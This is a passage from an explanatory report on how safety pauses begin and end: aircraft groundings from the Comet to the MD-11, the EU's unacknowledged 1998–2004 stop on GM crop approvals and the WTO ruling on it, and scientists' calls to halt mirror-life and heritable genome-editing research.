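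Regulators had disagreed before the MAX about when a grounded aircraft could fly again. In June 1979 European regulators let their airlines' DC-10s return to service, while the FAA kept American ones grounded until 13 July and banned foreign ones from US airspace. In 1981 a US appeals court held that the ban on foreign DC-10s had violated an international agreement under which countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates.

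### What was known when other types returned

How long a type stayed grounded depended on what was wrong and how hard it was to fix, and several types flew again before anyone had officially established the cause.

| Aircraft | Stopped | Allowed to return | What was known at the restart | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet 1 | January 1954 | March 1954 | Cause unknown | Modifications against suspected causes |
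| Comet | April 1954 | 1958, as the Comet 4 | Metal fatigue in the cabin | Redesigned fuselage |
| DC-10 | June 1979 | July 1979 | A maintenance method had damaged the engine mount | Inspections and a ban on the method |
| Boeing 787 | January 2013 | April 2013 | Batteries had overheated, but nobody knew what had set them off | New battery design in a sealed steel box |
| 737 MAX | March 2019 | November 2020 | Faulty sensor data had triggered MCAS | New software, other changes and pilot training |
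| Boeing 737-9 | 6 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 | A panel had come off, probably because of missing or loose bolts | Inspection of each aircraft |
| MD-11 | November 2025 | May 2026 | A cracked bearing had led to the loss of an engine | New bearings and more inspections |

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, returned to service too early in 1954. On 10 January, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of, with fire as a leading suspect. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

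Investigators at Farnborough then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The fuselage split in June 1954, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, when fatigue cracks spread from the corner of an opening in the metal skin. Wreckage recovered from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and the Comet 4 entered passenger service in October 1958.

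The DC-10 returned to service within six weeks of being grounded in 1979. On 25 May, an American Airlines DC-10 had crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people, after an engine tore off along with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing. The airline had been using a forklift to remove each engine and pylon as one unit, which could crack the mount. Inspectors found similar cracks on other aircraft. The FAA could therefore ban the method and order inspections without waiting for the investigators' final report, which came out in December.

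The 787 was a harder case because Boeing's engineers never found the root cause of its battery failures. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan. Boeing considered about 80 possible causes and designed a fix that did not depend on knowing which was right. It added insulation between the battery's cells to stop one from overheating the next, narrowed the battery's range of charging voltages, and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry smoke and gases out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the design in April.

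In their final report, in late 2014, US investigators concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had caused the Boston fire, but they could not determine for certain what had caused the short circuit. The fix had already been tested in service by January 2014, when a cell in another 787's battery overheated on the ground in Tokyo and the damage stayed inside the box. The BOAC engineers had also tried to cover every possibility in 1954, but they had no way to contain the failure of a pressurised cabin. Returning an aircraft to service when the cause is unknown is easier to defend if the fix works for all plausible causes and engineers can test it by making the part fail on purpose.

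On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the MAX, soon after take-off. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and airlines found loose bolts on others. The FAA used data from airlines' inspections of the first 40 aircraft to develop its inspection instructions. On 24 January, it allowed each 737-9 to return to service once mechanics had checked its panels, bolts and fittings. Investigators reported in February that four bolts had probably been missing when the Alaska aircraft left Boeing's factory. The FAA did not need to know how that happened before allowing flights to resume, because mechanics could check each aircraft for missing bolts.

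### The MD-11 in 2026

The MD-11 crash in Louisville killed the plane's three crew members and 12 people on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* (January 2026) traced the likely failure to a bearing at the rear of the left pylon, held by two metal lugs, or loops. Fatigue cracks had started at a groove inside the ring around the bearing's ball, and the ring had broken in two. According to Aviation Week, a broken ring puts uneven loads on the lugs, which can then crack too.

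Boeing had told airlines in 2011 that such a bearing failure would not endanger a flight. Its engineers had calculated that if one lug broke, the other would hold the engine, but on the UPS aircraft both broke. Investigators found ten earlier bearing failures, of which seven had been reported to Boeing, four to the FAA and two to both. After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three.

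In May 2026, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for returning the MD-11 to service. FedEx made its first commercial MD-11 flight since November after replacing the suspect component (Kulisch, *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*). Owners must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, where a cycle is one take-off and landing (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, Associated Press). That limit is well below the 6,058 cycles flown by an MD-11 on which mechanics found a cracked lug in 2007.

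The NTSB was still investigating. OPB's *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (2026) noted on 19 May that the agency had not yet said what it thought had caused the crash, and in July Funk expected the final report in late 2026 or early 2027. In April, Rep. McGarvey's office had sent a letter urging the FAA to ground the type permanently, citing its structural weaknesses and declining use. The argument for letting it return was that engineers understood well how the part failed and that replacing the bearings early would interrupt that process. But the new replacement schedule depends on analysis by Boeing, whose earlier analysis of the same part was wrong.

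UPS retired its MD-11s rather than repair them. FedEx returned its MD-11s to service one at a time. Four were flying by late June, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* (2026). By early December FedEx was using 24 of 28, with an average age of 33 years, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that the company plans to retire the type by 2032. The NTSB is investigating a runway overrun by one of FedEx's MD-11s in Miami in late November.

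The six-month grounding cost FedEx about $175 million, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026). MD-11s make up only about 4% of FedEx's cargo fleet of nearly 700 aircraft, so the company could keep delivering parcels without them.

### Why the criteria can be so exact

A crash usually leaves evidence that investigators can examine for months. They matched the Comet's wreckage to the damage in the water tank, and the broken lugs from Louisville disproved Boeing's claim that one lug would hold. Flight recorders also show, second by second, what the aircraft and its crew did.

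Aircraft of one type are also built to the same drawings, so a fault found in one can lead to an instruction that covers all of them. Engineers can feed false sensor data to a flight simulator or overheat a battery in a laboratory. They can then fly the modified aircraft without passengers, because a grounding does not have to stop test flights. The FAA can also issue special permits for individual flights, although for the MD-11 it had to approve each one case by case.

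Regulators also have a numerical standard for some risks. US rules require that no single failure can prevent a safe landing, and that any combination of failures that could do so is "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose each of two sensors gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will do so in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But a single cause, such as ice or a maintenance error, can affect both sensors at once, which makes the true risk much higher.

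Service records can show that a safety estimate is wrong. Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the second battery failed. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of failures by then would have been at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more about 1 in 20,000. The two incidents therefore showed that the estimate was almost certainly wrong, even though nobody knew why.

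### The system that had certified the MAX

The same agency had certified the original MAX under the same rules in 2017. Laris, Aratani and Duncan (2020) report in *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes* that investigators blamed lax government oversight and problems in the certification process. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without ensuring that everyone at the FAA who needed to know understood the change. Its safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within seconds.

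*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the original design broke the certification rules. Its evidence comes from the six design issues that the FAA listed when it cleared the aircraft to fly again. If the paper is right, the main problem was that Boeing and the FAA had misapplied adequate rules, and stricter rules alone would not have prevented the crashes.

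Supervision of older MD-11s had a similar weakness. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs and other parts from 19,900 to 29,260 cycles, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so under the original schedule mechanics should already have inspected those parts in detail.

The criticism is weaker against the return criteria than against the original certificates. In 2020 the FAA knew which failure it was looking for, and outside experts, foreign regulators and the public all examined the proposed fix. Before the crashes, FAA staff had to find an unknown weakness among thousands of parts and calculations, working mostly from the manufacturer's own analysis. But even a thorough review of a known fault reveals little about other faults, such as the missing bolts on a 737-9 that Boeing delivered three years later.

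The FAA also changed who checks the aircraft. When it cleared the MAX to fly again, it kept the job of issuing airworthiness certificates to newly built ones and promised to inspect each in person, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). In September 2025 it began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing certificates for some aircraft. Production quality over the next eight months was comparable whoever issued them, so the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing on 20 July 2026. That comparison is reasonable evidence that Boeing can check whether an aircraft matches its approved design, but it is not evidence that the design is safe. The FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical design work for the smaller MAX-7, which it approved in August 2026 after almost a decade of review.

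## Why did the European Union stop approving genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004?

The EU approved a GM product in October 1998 and then no other until May 2004, although EU law required officials to keep processing applications. No one ever issued an order that halted approvals of GM crops and set conditions for resuming them.

### How the EU approved a GM crop

Until October 2002 the main law was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), usually called Directive 90/220. It forbade companies to sell a living GM organism, such as seed or whole grain, without written consent. National authorities were supposed to consent only once they were satisfied that the release would be safe for people and the environment, so the producer bore the burden of proof. An application could go through five steps:

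1. The company applied in the country where it first wanted to sell the product and supplied a risk assessment. The national authority had 90 days to reject the application or send it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, with a favourable opinion.
2. The Commission passed the file to the other member states, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If none objected, the first country gave its consent, and the company could sell the product throughout the EU.
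3. If a country objected and the authorities could not agree, the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of national representatives, who voted by qualified majority.
4. If the committee did not support the draft, the Commission sent it to the Council, where national ministers vote, again by qualified majority. If the Council had not acted after three months, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal.
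5. After a favourable decision, the first country still had to issue the written consent.

The EU's fifteen members then had 87 votes in the Council, weighted roughly by population, and a qualified majority required 62. Countries with 26 votes could therefore block a majority. In theory, they could only delay an approval, because the Commission had to act if the Council did not.

But the 90-day clock stopped whenever an authority was waiting for more information from the company, and no deadline applied to the final written consent. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) points out that the procedure as a whole had no maximum length.

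Once a product had consent, a country could not normally restrict it. But the directive's safeguard clause let a government provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to think the product endangered health or the environment. The EU then had three months to decide the matter by the same voting procedure.

### Mad cow disease and the declarations of June 1999

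GM crops reached Europe during a crisis over beef safety. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government acknowledged that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to humans. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but Herzog and Parson note that the crisis had reduced people's trust in the food industry. By the late 1990s, most people in several European countries disapproved of GM organisms, and vandals repeatedly disrupted field trials. Some opponents worried about damage to ecosystems, while others distrusted agribusiness or expected regulators to side with it.

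Governments began to tighten the rules before they changed the law. Environment ministers agreed on 22 December 1998 to interpret the existing directive in line with parts of a planned revision, according to CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. They negotiated the revision in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999. France and Greece wanted a formal moratorium, but European Voice (1999) reported that the ministers did not adopt one.

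Two groups of countries then made separate declarations, both of which appear in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget). Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Traceability means keeping records that let inspectors follow a GM product through the supply chain.

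Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach". They intended not to authorise any GM product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on the environment or human health.

Herzog and Parson count twelve states that planned to suspend authorisations, but this combines two groups that set different conditions. New legislation would satisfy five of the states, regardless of what scientists learned about GM crops in the meantime. The other seven asked for evidence of safety, which the directive already required, but their wording was stricter than the directive's. If they meant "no adverse effect" literally, probably no crop could pass, GM or conventional.

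The five countries had 30 votes between them, enough to block a majority without the other seven. Germany had signed the milder declaration, but its environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that there would be "a de facto moratorium", although ministers could not legally use the term, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

### How the stop worked in practice

The Commission at first resisted a general suspension. BioWorld reported that Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, said it did not seem practical and that the Commission had a "clear legal obligation" to follow the directive's procedures. More than a dozen applications were pending. EU officials nevertheless told European Voice that approvals would probably stop until the new rules were in place, which they expected in 2002.

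The officials were right about the stop, although it lasted longer than they expected. Applications got stuck at every stage. According to Wüger, member states repeatedly asked companies for more information, which was legitimate in any single case. Many companies agreed to meet some of the planned new requirements early, but when the new directive took effect in October 2002, they still had to update their applications, and the authorities had to assess them again. A few products got through the rest of the procedure, but the national authority then withheld the final consent.

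The five countries could block approvals for years only because the Commission did not use its power to adopt decisions without a majority. The Commission had good political reasons not to, since it would have had to impose an unpopular product on governments that had publicly promised to stop it. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that the five countries, the Commission or both had prevented approvals by their actions or omissions, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

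Some governments also blocked crops that the EU had approved before the stop. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg imposed nine bans under safeguard clauses, which were meant to allow a provisional ban for a few months while the EU examined a specific danger. The Commission and the EU's scientific committees reviewed each ban and found none justified. The countries kept them all, and the Commission did not start legal proceedings, so a ban could last for years after the review. The Commission eventually proposed lifting national bans, but ministers upheld them in June 2005, according to *Environment Council* (2005) by the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union.

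### New rules and the first approvals

The EU adopted the revised law, Directive 2001/18, in March 2001. It limited each consent to ten years and made companies monitor their products after putting them on the market. The directive did not meet the five countries' condition, because the rules on labelling and traceability were still missing.

The EU adopted those rules in September 2003 in two regulations. One covered the authorisation of GM food and animal feed, and gave the risk assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority instead of the country that received the application. The other required companies to label GM products and keep records of them along the supply chain. The rules also covered ingredients such as starch from GM maize, even if they no longer contained modified DNA.

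In May 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn called Bt11 for import as food, acting alone after the member states failed to reach a qualified majority. Wüger found that every new approval up to early 2006 came from the Commission, because the Council regularly could not reach a majority for or against. Herzog and Parson credit the new regulations with adding ways around such deadlocks. But the 1990 directive already allowed the Commission to act after three months, so the Commission's willingness to use that power probably mattered more.

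No new safety finding seems to have played a part in ending the stop, and the five countries had not asked for one. The EU's own scientific committees had already judged many of the products safe while the stop was in force, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006), a fact sheet from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). USTR was a party to the trade dispute, but Herzog and Parson likewise report that several scientific reviews found GM crops to have risks similar to those of conventional crops. If new evidence had ended the stop, some of the governments that opposed approvals should have changed their votes, but the continuing deadlock suggests that few did. The stop therefore ended in something closer to a procedural settlement, though an incomplete one, since many governments never accepted the result.

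Trade pressure may also help explain why approvals resumed. The United States, Canada and Argentina began a case at the WTO in May 2003, and USTR suggested that the later approvals were "perhaps in response". The complaint may well have made the Commission more willing to act without a majority. But EU officials had predicted in 1999 that approvals would resume after the new rules took effect, so the rules probably explain a good part of the timing.

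### The case at the World Trade Organization

The three exporting countries challenged the general stop, the delays to 27 individual products and the national bans. They relied mainly on the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as diseases, pests and unsafe food. The agreement requires governments to base such rules on a risk assessment and to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay".

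The WTO panel on biotech products issued its reports on 29 September 2006, more than three years after the case began. WTO panels normally take six months, but this one repeatedly postponed its report, partly because it consulted scientific experts and partly because all four parties asked for more time. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* summarises the reports.

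The panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999, the month of the declarations, to August 2003, when the WTO established the panel, although the EU had categorically denied applying one. The panel also found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, both in general and for 24 of the 27 products. The EU had argued that requests for more information and work on new legislation were legitimate reasons for taking longer. According to USTR, the panel found no scientific or regulatory justification for the moratorium.

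But the panel rejected an important part of the exporters' argument, that the stop itself was a health and safety measure. As Wüger explained before the final report came out, if the panel had accepted this, the EU would have had to produce a risk assessment covering GM products as a group, and the panel would almost certainly have had to enter the debate about their safety. The panel classified the stop as a procedural decision to delay final approvals, so the EU had broken the rule against undue delay but not the rule requiring a risk assessment.

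The national bans were different because both sides agreed that they were safety measures. The EU defended them under a provision that lets governments act temporarily when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The panel rejected this defence because it saw no sign that the evidence was too limited for a proper risk assessment, and none of the bans was based on such an assessment. This was the only point on which the panel had to decide whether safety evidence was lacking.

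The WTO panel did not decide whether GM products are safe or differ from conventional ones. It also did not question the EU's right to assess risks before approving a product, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, which discusses the panel's interim report, says that countries could still adopt strict laws and reject applications under them. On this reading, the EU could lawfully have refused a GM crop after a proper assessment, but could not lawfully have left the application unanswered for years.

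The panel also avoided saying whether the moratorium was over. It recommended that the EU comply "if, and to the extent that," the moratorium had not ended, according to an account republished by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of groups critical of trade agreements. The Commission called the ruling obsolete because it had since decided on ten applications and was reviewing more than thirty others. USTR replied that a few approvals did not end a moratorium while many products remained stalled.

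US industry groups estimated that the halt in approvals had cost American exporters about $300 million a year since 1998. At that rate, the loss between the last approval in October 1998 and the next in May 2004 would be about $1.7 billion. The groups had an interest in a high figure, and some of the sales might have disappeared anyway, since many European shoppers did not want GM food. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the US government also argued that Europe's example had encouraged some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and had held back research.

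The ruling had little immediate effect. The EU promised to comply and agreed to a deadline of November 2007, which the parties extended to January 2008. That month the United States asked for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions, and the EU objected. The two sides suspended the resulting arbitration in February 2008, and the Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending.

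### The problem of a pause nobody acknowledges

Because nobody formally adopted the moratorium, the parties could not even agree on when it had existed.

| Basis for the dates | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Record of approvals | October 1998 | May 2004 |
| US government's position | October 1998 | Still in force in September 2006 |
| WTO panel's finding | June 1999 | Not before August 2003 |
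| EU's official position | Never began | Not applicable |

The Commission had legal reasons to deny that the moratorium existed. Bjerregaard had said in 1999 that the directive obliged it to process applications, so an admission would have suggested that the EU was breaking its own law. An admission would also have helped the exporters at the WTO, where the EU maintained that approvals had just slowed down. The denial was only partly cynical, because no EU institution had voted for a moratorium and each request for more information could have an innocent explanation. The pattern was clear only when all the applications were considered together.

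A pause is hard to end well when officials deny that it exists. The NRC's halt also began unofficially, but utilities eventually got a list of requirements to meet. A company seeking approval for a GM crop had no such list. It could answer one country's questions and then receive more from another, and no official could tell it what would be enough, because officially nothing was stopping the application. The five countries had named a condition for resuming approvals in 1999, but it did not bind the Commission or the other governments.

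The years without approvals did little to settle the scientific dispute. Herzog and Parson give three reasons: health and environmental risks were only some of the opponents' concerns, the opponents distrusted the experts who assessed those risks, and the EU never acknowledged the stop as a deliberate pause to study them. Without that acknowledgement, nobody had to say which questions research should answer before approvals resumed.

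Still, Herzog and Parson think the moratorium may have served the EU better than the alternatives. Governments that could not agree on GM crops avoided a direct confrontation while they negotiated new rules. The long dispute may also have tired both sides enough to accept a compromise. This argument is plausible but hard to test. Exporters and seed companies bore much of the burden of the moratorium.

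### National opt-outs and gene-edited plants

By late 2014, European governments were close to a compromise that would let countries keep their national bans in return for easier approval at EU level. Both sides denounced it. A 2015 amendment to Directive 2001/18 allowed a country or region to opt out of growing a GM crop for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or economic effects on farmers. Seventeen countries and four regions in two others opted out that year.

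Under the safeguard clause, a government that objected to GM farming for political or moral reasons had to claim that a crop was dangerous and defend that claim against the EU's own scientists. The opt-outs let it refuse the crop for those reasons without disputing the risk assessment. They cover only cultivation, so they did not settle disagreements about imported food and feed.

A similar argument later arose over gene editing. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM laws covered organisms made with new methods of mutagenesis, which change an organism's own DNA. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation applies to plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which alters DNA at chosen places, or cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants that can already crossbreed with the crop.

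The regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are considered equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones. Once authorities have verified that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GM legislation, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy*. The reasoning is that it needs no special safety assessment because breeders could have produced something like it by ordinary methods. Category 2 plants remain under the GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026).

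The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission has to settle the details by then, including what information companies must provide to show that a plant belongs in category 1. Until that date, plants in both categories need the same approval as any other GM crop.

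## Do pauses begin before harm or only after an accident?

Scientists began the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the influenza pause of 2012 before anyone had come to harm. Regulators imposed the reactor licensing halt and the aircraft groundings after something had gone wrong.

The other two pauses each followed an accident, but the harm they were meant to prevent was still hypothetical. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 followed laboratory accidents with other germs, and the European stop on GM crops followed mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with GM crops. In each case the accident made people doubt the institutions in charge of safety, and so doubt that those institutions could control another risk.

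### Who starts a pause, and how quickly

| Pause | What prompted it | Who stopped the work | Time from prompt to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | A new method, described at a conference | Leading biologists | 13 months |
| Influenza research (2012) | Two announced experiments | The researchers themselves | Some months |
| GM crops (1998) | Distrust after mad cow disease | National governments | About two and a half years |
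| Gain-of-function funding (2014) | Laboratory accidents with other germs | US government | Some months |
| Reactor licensing (1979) | A partial meltdown | The regulator | Almost none in practice, six months to a formal vote |
| 737 MAX (2019) | Two crashes | Regulators | One to three days after the second crash, over four months after the first |
| MD-11 (2025) | One crash | The regulator | Four days |

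The pauses that insiders started all came before any harm, largely because of the fields they worked in. Aviation and nuclear regulators could act as soon as something went wrong. No agency had that power over recombinant DNA in 1974, so only the biologists themselves could have stopped the work quickly. Governments did control permission to sell GM crops, and they withheld it without waiting for an accident.

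Grounding aircraft is the fastest kind of pause, but regulators do not always act quickly after an accident. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though its own analysts expected more crashes without a fix.

A pause that comes before any harm has no obvious start date. Three years passed between Pollack's telephone call to Berg and the Berg letter. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe describes a similar problem with mirror life, organisms that nobody can yet build. Zakaria told Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, that many of the people involved think it is too early for rules but have not said what signs would show that the time has come.

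A pause that follows an accident can be broader than one that begins before any harm. Aircraft accidents tend to lead to narrow pauses, but the accident at Three Mile Island damaged one reactor and held up dozens of others. The Berg letter, written before any accident, covered only two types of experiment. The scope seems to depend on how many other things people think share the same fault. The FAA could limit the extension of its MD-11 order to two older models because it knew which aircraft had similar engine mounts. The NRC could not single out reactors in this way, since any reactor might have a small fault that its operators could make worse.

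### Does an accident show what must be fixed?

After an accident, investigators can look for the broken part, and what they find seems to determine the criteria for restarting. They have nothing to examine when a harm is only feared. For example, after a panel blew out of a 737-9, probably because bolts were missing, mechanics checked the bolts on other 737-9s.

The claim that accidents supply criteria for restarting is less convincing for the other accidents. Engineers never found the root cause of the 787's battery fires, and they learned so little from the first Comet crash that they let the aircraft fly again with its fatal weakness. After Three Mile Island, investigators soon understood the stuck valve, but the NRC still had to work out which other improvements a new reactor needed. The laboratory accidents of 2014 supplied no criteria for resuming work on altered influenza viruses,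 because finding every forgotten vial of smallpox would not show whether a more transmissible flu virus was safe to make. An accident supplies restart criteria mainly when it happens to a standardised product and engineers can reproduce the failure or inspect for it.

A feared harm can also supply criteria if someone describes precisely enough how it could happen. In 1999 members of the public worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the planet. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how physicists addressed this fear without pausing the project. One concern was that the collider could produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions on the Moon without destroying it. From this the physicists calculated upper bounds on the risk,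 ranging from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion depending on their assumptions.

A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, put the upper limit on the risk at two in 100 million and called it safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even this was too high. With about six billion people alive, a risk of two in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and no one would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The physicists had evidence about the size of the risk but no agreed standard to compare it with. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance.

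Biologists usually have no natural experiment as good as the Moon. The available evidence can differ greatly from one feared harm to another, as it did in two recent campaigns over mirror life and heritable genome editing.

### Mirror life

Amino acids, sugars and many other molecules have left- and right-handed forms, and living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 researchers called for a halt to attempts to create one, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

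Two researchers explain the danger of mirror bacteria in an essay for Think Global Health. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants. Researchers thought someone could build them within 10 to 30 years. In early 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life without convincing evidence that the risks would not be severe.

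Governments agreed in January 1946 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This timing is unusual for such a serious threat.

A de facto pause on mirror life seems to exist. The two essayists know of no scientist who is still trying to create it, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* also reports no known project. But Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium in February 2026, although several US funders had refused to support the work and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not adopted even a minimal moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life.

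Governments have since taken small further steps. The US policy of July 2026 denies federal money to research on mirror organisms. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an expert group that is drafting recommendations for governments and includes senior scientists from Europe and China. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026.

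Scientists have given up little so far. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning whose company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Drugs made from mirror molecules could last longer because the body breaks them down more slowly.

It is harder to agree on where work on molecules should stop. The main dispute is over a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce but also remove a major obstacle to creating mirror life. Fady would prefer that nobody make one but could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell. Oehm wants the boundary set well short of a living bacterium, so that a small violation would not be a disaster.

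Some scientists doubt that mirror cells would be dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, though computer simulations suggest that few would.

Researchers can investigate much of this without making a mirror bacterium, and Fady's centre is offering grants for such experiments. Evidence could therefore, in principle, satisfy the Asilomar statement's restart criterion. But the signatories did not say what evidence would be convincing, and reassuring results about human immunity would not show what mirror bacteria might do to crops or wildlife.

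### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, became a practical prospect after 2012, when scientists turned a bacterial system called CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. In spring 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of those scientists, and colleagues including Berg and Baltimore published a letter in *Science* urging caution. According to *Emerging ethical perspectives*, they knew that a Chinese team was about to report the first CRISPR experiments on human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

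Several organisations took positions that year but asked for different things. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* records that Doudna's group "strongly discouraged" clinical use, while the International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on it. Both supported laboratory research. The NIH said it would not fund any gene editing in embryos. In December an international summit in Washington concluded that heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its safety and there was "broad societal consensus", as *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts. Two years later the US National Academies outlined when heritable editing might be acceptable and called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

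In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited. A court later revealed a third child, and He spent three years in prison. The next call for a moratorium came in March 2019 from eighteen scientists and ethicists. They wanted governments to declare publicly that they would not allow clinical use of heritable genome editing for about five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*).

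The 2015 calls were therefore anticipatory, while the 2019 call followed an incident. But He's experiment was a violation rather than a technical failure that engineers could repair. No one has reported health problems in the two girls. The incident mainly showed that strong discouragement from scientists had not been enough, and the 2019 signatories turned to governments.

No international moratorium followed. US regulations forbid editing embryos that could become babies (NPR, 2025), but some observers think the rules could change. Three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 and reaffirmed it that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call in August 2026. By then, Undark (2026) had counted three start-ups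 interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. One closed in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs another, Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited human embryos that it did not intend to use for pregnancy. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* quotes Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, as saying that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among US academic laboratories. The stem cell society had explicitly supported laboratory research in 2015, so whether the team broke an agreement depends on which one is meant. NIH's refusal to fund such work did not stop the team, whose funders included a Czech institute, a private foundation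 and a company.

Egli's embryos had no large deletions and few small unintended changes, but most were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same DNA. Further laboratory work might solve that problem, but it cannot supply all the missing evidence. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that the real safety question involves the birth and long-term follow-up of a child. A moratorium on clinical use forbids this. Experiments also cannot produce the social consensus that the 2015 summit asked for.

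### Why insiders ask for a pause

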